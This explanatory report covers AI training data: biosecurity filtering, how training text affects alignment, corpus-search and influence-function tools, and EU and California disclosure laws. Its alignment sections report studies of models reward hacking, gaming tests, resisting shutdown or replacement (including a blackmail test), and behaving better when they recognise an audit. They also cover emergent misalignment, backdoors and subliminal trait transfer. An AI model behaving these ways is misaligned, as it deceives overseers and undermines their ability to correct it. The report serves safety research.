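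*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that removing a whole field of science gives more lasting protection than removing a niche topic. Evo 2's exclusion was narrow because viruses share much of their biology with the organisms they infect. An attacker can also download many viral genomes from public databases, whereas good text about weapons is harder to find.

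### Restricting access to biological data

If an attacker can easily use public data to restore knowledge missing from a model, another option is to control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of controls. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), most biological data would stay open, and only a narrow part that greatly increases the potential for misuse would be protected, much as sensitive health records are. Axios contrasts this with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a parallel system for the models, with checks on users that depend on how risky the tool is.

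Controls could matter most for data that is still scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a report by the US National Academies, notes that there are few good datasets outside areas such as protein sequences and structures. If a dangerous ability depends on careful measurements that only a few laboratories can make, restricting those measurements could delay that ability, but it can't withdraw data that is already public.

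Data access controls could also slow useful research in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the early months of the pandemic, when researchers immediately needed data on a new and dangerous virus. A system could release data faster during outbreaks, but somebody would have to decide quickly which data is safe to share. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* supports restrictions but says nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm that they would provide meaningful extra time.

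### Missing text supplied or inferred

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

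One reply is that anyone who can find the right document could read it themselves. This is convincing for isolated facts, but less so when a capable agent can search hundreds of papers, connect them and explain the result to a novice. A company that runs its own model can restrict the model's search tools and monitor its work. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give monitors more to detect. These safeguards don't help when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

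A model may also infer missing facts from harmless text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites experiments in which language models combined scattered hints from their training data. It lists as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that has passed a filter. Removing more of the surrounding science makes such inferences harder, but also makes the model less useful to legitimate users.

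General tests can miss the loss of useful knowledge, just as they can miss the loss of a dialect. A filter that removes much of virology could make the model useless to a vaccine researcher but barely change its average score. Token filtering and removable modules should reduce the damage, and a company could offer the full model to vetted scientists. But some knowledge may be both harmful and useful, in which case no method can separate the two.

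### Whether filtering weakens as models grow

In the published experiments, filtering became more effective with scale by one measure. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The larger the models were, the further the filtered one fell behind on the removed subjects. Rathi and Radford found the same trend. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language skills, which they can pick up from any text, while large models learn more facts that only specialised text provides.

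In Roland's experiments, larger models also recovered less of the missing knowledge during fine-tuning. But the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens, which was a smaller share of a larger model's training data, and an attacker could use more.

A larger filtered model can be more dangerous than a smaller one even if it falls further behind an unfiltered model. Roland and colleagues note that larger filtered models still knew more about the removed subjects than smaller ones did. Suppose a developer filters documents for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest current ones. A thirtyfold slowdown, as in Rathi and Radford's largest model, would leave it equal on the removed subjects to an unfiltered model trained with 1.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly as many as were used for GPT-4. A 7,000-fold slowdown would put it below GPT-3. The slowdown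 might be greater at that scale, but the developer would still have to judge whether the model's remaining ability is dangerous, however far it trails an unfiltered model.

Large models may also learn more from the documents a filter misses, and their larger corpora contain more documents that it could miss. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse and filtering could become less effective once models can learn a dangerous skill from a few missed documents or from examples in a prompt. Removable parameters might help. As Shilov's models grew, less of the knowledge from unlabelled text leaked into the general parameters, though the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

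Filtering has not been tested near the scale where it matters most. O'Brien's models remain the largest in these comparisons of filtered and unfiltered text, and the biggest pretraining runs use roughly 20,000 times as much compute. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve. He worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution, and urges developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that also stop a model from learning or reasoning about dangerous material after release.

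## How training text shapes a model's behaviour

Safety filtering is meant to control what a model knows, but training text may also affect how a model behaves. It may influence whether the model is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The web contains many accounts of hostile AI, from science fiction to research papers about how AI systems might escape human control. Some researchers suspect that training on these accounts makes a model more likely to behave like the machines in them, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

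Pretraining teaches a base model to continue a text in a way that its corpus makes likely. If a prompt describes an AI assistant that could prevent its own shutdown, the likeliest continuation depends partly on what AI systems do in the corpus. A model can also act on a description of a behaviour without having seen examples of it. If its corpus mentions that a certain assistant always answers in German, the model may answer in German when a prompt gives it that assistant's name.

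### Adding stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the idea by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first model trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the total. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI system faces a tempting choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

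Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write the questions from articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles, but not those in the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

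| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour scored close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it had no real preference for misaligned actions. Its score on the textbook questions did not change. The good examples had a large effect on both sets of questions, although the same model wrote both in the same format.

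Adding good examples also worked better than removing text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues note that their good examples often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered corpus had almost no examples of such decisions. Developers therefore have little reason to remove all discussion of dangerous AI, though the researchers see a case for removing some of it, such as detailed accounts of how monitors read a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when somebody is watching.

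The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, which included 150,000 safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the model trained on good examples on 9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily once the model has learned to represent it clearly. But bad examples added near the end of training caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

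Good examples also worked when added late in training. Adding them only in the last 1% of training took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as including them throughout, and gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2%. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so the team trained only one model of each kind. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, which leading companies use heavily. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than working as an agent, where a model has to notice for itself that it could misbehave.

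### Attempts to extend the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a blog post from March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of its commercial model o4-mini. The company trained one copy on 230,000 stories of well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 stories of badly behaved AI, and a third on neither set. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. The company then trained all three copies with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, but gave them no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the stories.

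On Tice's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The effect mostly disappeared on tests that were less like the stories. On five of seven sets of chat tests, the two models trained on stories did about equally well. The model trained on good examples did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. All three models had about the same average score on tests where they worked as agents.

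Models trained on either set of stories did at least as well in chat as models trained on no stories. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI safety may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later, regardless of how the AI in the text behaves. The company calls the experiments preliminary and notes that it tried only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

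In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Its motive is either to follow a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions price, or to pick the cheapest crews. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

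When the motives conflicted in later tests, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on profit documents maximised profit 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples had not distinguished between the motives, so the difference came from the documents. But replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the motive opposed to each model's documents cut these rates to 13% and 46%.

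Talking to the models did not reveal this change. The charter model that now usually chose the cheapest crew still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who tests a model by asking about its values could therefore miss a change in what it does.

The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations of particular rules. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air complied with those two clauses 19% of the time without charter documents and 53% with them. A model with 27 billion parameters improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

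The type of post-training also mattered. In another model, charter documents raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run in one artificial world, and AI companies may have better methods.

Other documents have produced positive results. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's description of how Claude should behave, improved behaviour on agent tests that the training had not covered, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Documents may have more effect when they explain principles that post-training also teaches, as at Anthropic, than when they are stories followed by training only in mathematics and code. This is a guess, because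 nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model.

### Emergent misalignment

A model can also become misaligned through narrow post-training on a subject unrelated to AI. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in 2025 after fine-tuning chat models on programming answers that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) says that the models wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

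Training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. This suggests that the models learned something about the kind of assistant that would write the answers in their training data. An assistant that slips flaws into a user's program without mentioning them is careless or malicious, while one that supplies a flawed program for a security class is being helpful. A filter that examines only the code would treat the two insecure datasets alike, so developers who want to prevent emergent misalignment have to check the requests too.

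Data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on synthetic bad advice in several fields, including car maintenance, but not after fine-tuning on synthetic good advice in the same fields. Fine-tuning on human data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. Careless human answers may therefore be less dangerous than a large, consistent set of bad answers from a model. This is a reason to check synthetic post-training data for errors, even in harmless subjects.

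Replications have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o on all six of its tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 points, on a test of deception. But of 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, and Qwen3-235B became misaligned consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment in all four models it tested, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Both papers' results are consistent with large models being more susceptible, but size may not be the only factor. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models that behaved better at the start tended to deteriorate more, even after allowing for size.

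The damage appears easy to repair with further fine-tuning, but the repair can be incomplete. In OpenAI's experiments, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With an added prompt about coding, which resembled the original bad data, it gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions, as if it had an unintentional backdoor.

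### Faulty training environments

Reinforcement learning can create the same problem without any bad examples in the data. Suppose a training task is to write a program, which is scored with ten fixed tests. A model could write a program that recognises the ten inputs and returns the expected answers. That program would get full marks, so training would make such shortcuts more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, and models that learn it can become misaligned in other ways.

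Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this spread by adding synthetic documents to a model's midtraining. The documents presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the researchers hoped that the model would then not associate it with bad conduct in general. They then trained the model in environments with exploitable scorers. The documents led the model to describe reward hacking favourably and approve of its own hacks, but it still became strongly misaligned once it had learned to hack.

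A simpler method, inoculation prompting, prevented the broader misalignment in the same setting. The developer tells the model during reinforcement learning that exploiting the scorer is allowed, so a hack counts as following instructions. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can predictably create new associations but do not easily replace old ones, such as the link between cheating and other misconduct. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

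Inoculation prompting works only where the developer applies it, and developers would rather not reward cheating in the first place. Applying the prompts where they are needed and preventing rewards for cheating are both harder with many training environments. Anthropic uses thousands of environments, and 机器之心 reports that the company has linked some recent misconduct by its models to broken ones. The report gives no figure for how many incidents had this cause. Unlike a bad document in a corpus, a faulty scorer can reward the same behaviour thousands of times. A developer can reduce this risk by checking whether high-scoring attempts actually did the task and removing environments where they did not.

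### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Checking the content of synthetic data may not be enough either. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers prompted one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, even when it wasn't asked about its favourite animal.

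Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A likely explanation is that models with the same starting parameters respond to training in similar ways, so learning to imitate one kind of teacher output also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's in other respects.

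A filter that looks for mentions of cats could not remove the trait from a list of numbers. A developer would instead have to record which model produced each dataset and test that model for unwanted behaviour before training on its output. The danger is greatest when developers train a model on the output of a closely related model, as in self-distillation. Rephrasing web pages with an unrelated model should be safer in this respect, although a model trained on the rephrased text can still learn from false or harmful statements in it.

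The effect may also be narrower than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, pretraining and other training that adjusts all the parameters should carry less risk. The paper's experiments used open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA explanation may not apply to the GPT models.

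### Misalignment scores and model size

In December 2026, Kaplan argued that more pretraining is safer and gave the scores of four Anthropic models that went through post-training at about the same time. The scores, which 机器之心 reproduces, come from automated audits of misaligned behaviour, and lower scores are better.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
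| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls by about 16% from the smallest model to the largest. Kaplan attributes this to stronger base models generalising better from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. A model that recognises an audit could behave better during it than elsewhere.

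Other measurements make this caveat important. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's tools found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model recognised a test and that this affected its behaviour, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

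That estimate is needed because test awareness might explain the whole difference in misalignment score between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's score is 0.12 lower, and its share of test-aware transcripts is 7 percentage points higher. Awareness would account for the difference if it lowered a transcript's score by about 1.7 points on average (0.12 / 0.07). That would be a large effect, but the published figures don't rule it out.

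peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, 34% is well below 57%, so Fable 5.2 may have improved even without the sentence, unless it had already recognised the test in some of those attempts.

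### Pretraining or post-training

In most of these experiments, post-training data influenced the finished model more than pretraining data did. In Baines's dispatch task, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, and training GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code can change how it answers questions on any subject. OpenAI's reinforcement learning mostly erased the difference between the effects of good and bad stories. These comparisons may understate the role of pretraining because they varied only a small part of the text, and none of them shows how a model would behave if its whole corpus had been different.

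Pretraining seems to matter most where post-training leaves a choice open. Documents determined which motive the dispatcher followed when the examples were consistent with both, and they helped somewhat with rules that no example had demonstrated. This could matter for capable agents, since developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation an agent will meet. But the benefit was unreliable, and it disappeared when even a few later examples contradicted the documents.

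Anthropic's scores suggest that larger base models learn more general lessons from good post-training, and the replications of emergent misalignment suggest the same for bad post-training. If both are true, errors in post-training data will do more harm as models grow. Developers would then do better to repair faulty environments and check fine-tuning examples first. They could treat documents about well-behaved AI as a low-effort addition and test their effect again after reinforcement learning.

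## Inspecting training data and disclosing it

A developer who wants to know why a model misbehaves, or whether its training data included a test, may have to search trillions of tokens, which programs can do quickly. Outsiders can run the same programs on the training data of open projects, but for most leading models they have only the short summaries that new laws in Europe and California require.

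### Sampling and counting

The easiest way to inspect a corpus is to read a random sample. If 1,000 of 10,000 sampled documents are advertisements, advertisements make up about 10% of the corpus, give or take 0.6 percentage points, whether it has a million documents or 10 billion. Sampling works badly for rare material. If none of the 10,000 documents is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence), which is 3 million documents in a corpus of 10 billion.

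Finding rare material requires a program that reads the whole corpus. For *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran such a program on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. It splits a corpus into parts, counts something in each and adds up the results. When it counts runs of ten tokens, there are too many different runs to give each its own counter, so a hash function assigns every run to one of a fixed number of counters. Different runs sometimes share a counter, which makes their counts too high, but adding memory makes this rarer.

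The team found problems that nobody had documented. About half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, so a developer who trained on it for one epoch would have unintentionally repeated a lot of text. Its longest document was a 28-million-token encyclopedia from the pirated collection Books3. A row of ten question marks occurred 9 million times in the corpus C4.

### Searching for exact text

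Infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe, can count any phrase in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens in milliseconds. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the sorted list is:

| Text from this position to the end | Position |
|---|---|
| cat saw the dog | 2 |
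| dog | 5 |
| saw the dog | 3 |
| the cat saw the dog | 1 |
| the dog | 4 |

The suffix array is the column of positions. Sorting puts all the places where "the" occurs next to each other, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. To find each one, it checks the middle of the list, works out which half contains the place it is looking for, and repeats this with that half. In a list of a trillion positions, each search takes about 40 steps.

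The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position. One machine with 128 processors indexed RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days. Counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The indexes of RedPajama and three other corpora cover 5 trillion tokens in total.

One study measured how much of ordinary writing a program can predict by looking it up. For each token in a set of new documents, the program found the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in a corpus called the Pile, then checked what usually follows it there. This gave the right token 47% of the time, compared with 29% when the program used only the previous four tokens. When at least 15 preceding tokens matched, it was right more than 75% of the time. Finding some of a model's wording in its corpus is weak evidence of copying, because much of what people write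 would match too.

### Matching an answer to documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, built on infini-gram, that shows users where parts of a model's answer occur in its training data. The tool covers all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct, including post-training data.

For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the corpus, then drops runs that lie inside longer ones. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. For an answer of average length (458 tokens), it keeps 23 runs. The tool fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. The search takes 4.46 seconds on average.

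In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and the tool found one step of the solution word for word in the post-training data. The step was the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The match shows that the model was trained on this calculation, but not that it was trained on the problem, since many problems need the same step. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents the tool finds as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true.

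Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the effect of renaming variables in code. Each new name breaks a long match into shorter ones, which many unrelated programs share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below another search method, HST, on a scale where always ranking the true source first gives 100%. For passages of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable, OLMoTrace did better.

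### Influence functions

A document can affect an answer without sharing any wording with it. Influence functions estimate this effect by asking how the answer's probability would change if the document counted slightly more in training. The basic formula is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g(document) is the gradient of the document's log probability. It has one number per parameter and gives the direction to move the parameters to make the document more likely. The gradient g(answer) is defined the same way for the answer. H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how quickly the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

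The formula follows from two steps. Giving the document a little extra weight, ε, moves the parameters by ε × H⁻¹ × g(document), the point where the pull from the rest of the corpus balances the document's extra pull. Multiplying this move by g(answer) gives the change in the answer's log probability, and dividing by ε gives the influence. Suppose two parameters don't interact, and both gradients are 1 for each of them. If one is tightly constrained by the rest of the corpus, with a curvature of 10, it adds only 0.1 to the influence, while a loosely constrained one with a curvature of 0.1 adds 10.

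H has one entry for every pair of parameters. A model with 810 million parameters would need 6.6 × 10^17 entries, far too many to store. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the model's layers as independent and describes each layer with two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of H has 10^12 entries, but each table has only a million. EK-FAC then corrects the scale of the result along each main direction.

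The team applied this to four models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one answer they examined, an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential texts mainly shared phrases with the answer, while for the largest they were about related ideas, such as survival and machines with human feelings. This supports the suspicion that stories about AI affect how models talk about themselves, but it doesn't show that such stories affect what models do.

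The estimates have several known weaknesses:

- They describe a small change in a document's weight near the trained parameters. Grosse and colleagues checked them against further training that stayed close to the original model, which is easier to predict than training again from scratch without the document.
- A document with many copies may have little influence by itself, even if removing all the copies would change the answer.
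- The team studied base models smaller than the one behind the assistant whose answers they examined. Influence patterns changed with model size, so the team was unsure how far the results apply to the full-sized model.
- Checking every document requires its gradient, and computing all the gradients takes about as much compute as an epoch of training. Researchers therefore usually check only a sample, or documents that a text search has already found.

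A document that states a fact is also not always the one that taught it to the model. *TRAK* (2023) introduces an attribution method that needs less computation than earlier ones. It describes a test in which researchers train a model further on article abstracts and note which facts it gets right only afterwards. An attribution method then has to find the abstracts that state each fact. Ordinary text search did this better than TRAK, but removing TRAK's picks from the training data hurt the model's accuracy more than removing the text search's picks.

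*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method, previously restricted to base models, to fine-tuned models. It traces how a pretraining document changes the base model and how that change carries over to the fine-tuned one. In a test on a single stage of training, EK-FAC gave the best balance of accuracy and compute. An older method, Arnoldi, gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much compute per comparison. The model in that test had only about 1.6 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy at the size of commercial models.

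### Safety questions that need the data

If a model gives dangerous instructions, its developer needs to know whether it recalled them or worked them out, because a safety filter can't easily stop a model from combining harmless facts. Searching the training data for exact matches can find a source that the model copied, but finding no match doesn't prove that the model worked the instructions out, because it may have reworded a document.

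Search can also show whether test questions leaked into the training data, though it misses reworded ones. Tracing a behaviour to its origin is harder. Exact search can find 250 planted documents among billions if the backdoor's trigger is known, but not if nobody suspects the trigger. A general tendency to deceive has no trigger phrase to search for. Developers can use influence functions to identify documents that may have contributed to a behaviour, then test them by retraining the model without them, which is expensive.

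The table compares what outsiders can do with different kinds of model.

| Question | Data published (Olmo 3) | Only the model published (Llama 3.1) | Neither published (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the corpus contain this passage? | Search for it | Measure the passage's probability, which detects only memorised text | Ask the model to continue it, if its safeguards allow |
| Did this test leak? | Search for the questions | Look for suspicious answers and probabilities | Look for suspicious answers |
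| Which documents caused this behaviour? | Estimate influence, or train again without them | Guess from the model's behaviour | Guess from the model's behaviour |
| What did the filters remove? | Run the filters again | Rely on the developer's description | Rely on the developer's description |

The best evidence about training data therefore comes from models weaker than the leading ones. Disclosure laws are meant to make more information available about the data used to train the leading models.

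### The European Union's summaries

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, nine days after the European Commission published a template for the summaries. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Companies can say less about licensed data than about other sources, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Companies that train a model further on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

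The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the Commission did not say which companies received them (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

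Many summaries are missing or vague. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 80 summaries and listed 46 other models that appeared to need one. It has graded 64 of the 80 from A+ to F, including these:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
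| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades depend on AIAL's own scoring method, but the high marks for open projects show that a developer can complete the form in useful detail.

### What OpenAI disclosed

In its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported the amount of text by ticking "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three options. Llama 3.1's 16 trillion tokens and Qwen3's 36 trillion would fall in the same range, and the next option down covers everything from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Forecasters can't use such wide ranges to check how fast datasets are growing.

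Common Crawl is the only public dataset that OpenAI names. Readers can learn little from this about what the model was trained on, since different filters can turn the same crawl into very different datasets. In the form's field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists only types of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". On whether it has licensed data commercially, it ticks "Other" rather than yes or no, and describes "broad partnerships" that may include access to unpublished content.

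OpenAI disclosed that it used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and paid experienced professionals to create examples of office work. It generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and also used specialised models from other companies, which it does not name. Knowing which models generated the data matters for safety because models may pass hidden traits to closely related models through data that looks harmless.

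Readers can't check these answers, and some are puzzling. OpenAI says its crawler's data dates from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. OpenAI also says in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it began collecting data in about 2018. The 2013 date might refer to when older archives saved the pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

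### California's law and the challenge to it

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post "a high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites (*Civil Code section 3111*). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics that the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

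OpenAI answered with a few paragraphs that cover all its systems together and give the amount of data only as "trillions of tokens". The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their statements on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller companies' statements can be just as general. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that the company trained on another model's output, but its description of sources doesn't identify that model.

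Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, that the requirements are too vague, and that forcing xAI to reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property. California replies that the summaries contain ordinary facts about a product. Its attorney general told the appeals court that they "will help consumers decide" which model to use (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

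On 4 March 2026 a district judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law still applied. The ruling will decide only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the case, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the court's reasoning could undermine other existing and future transparency laws.

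Outside groups have mostly argued for the law. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in favour of a relaxed standard of judicial review for laws that require accurate information about commercial products. AI researchers told the court that secret training data can hide personal information, leaked test questions and illegal material (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). They are right about the risk, but a summary as general as OpenAI's would not reveal any of these problems. LawAI sees little merit in xAI's argument that the exemptions for security and defence systems show that the law discriminates by content.

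### How much to disclose

Companies have valuable secrets in their data. xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", and that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. This is plausible, because better data may account for most recent gains in pretraining efficiency. But the value probably lies more in how data is filtered and mixed than in totals, and a company could publish its number of tokens or its share of synthetic text without helping rivals much. Companies also have a less respectable reason for secrecy, since a list of sources would help copyright owners sue them.

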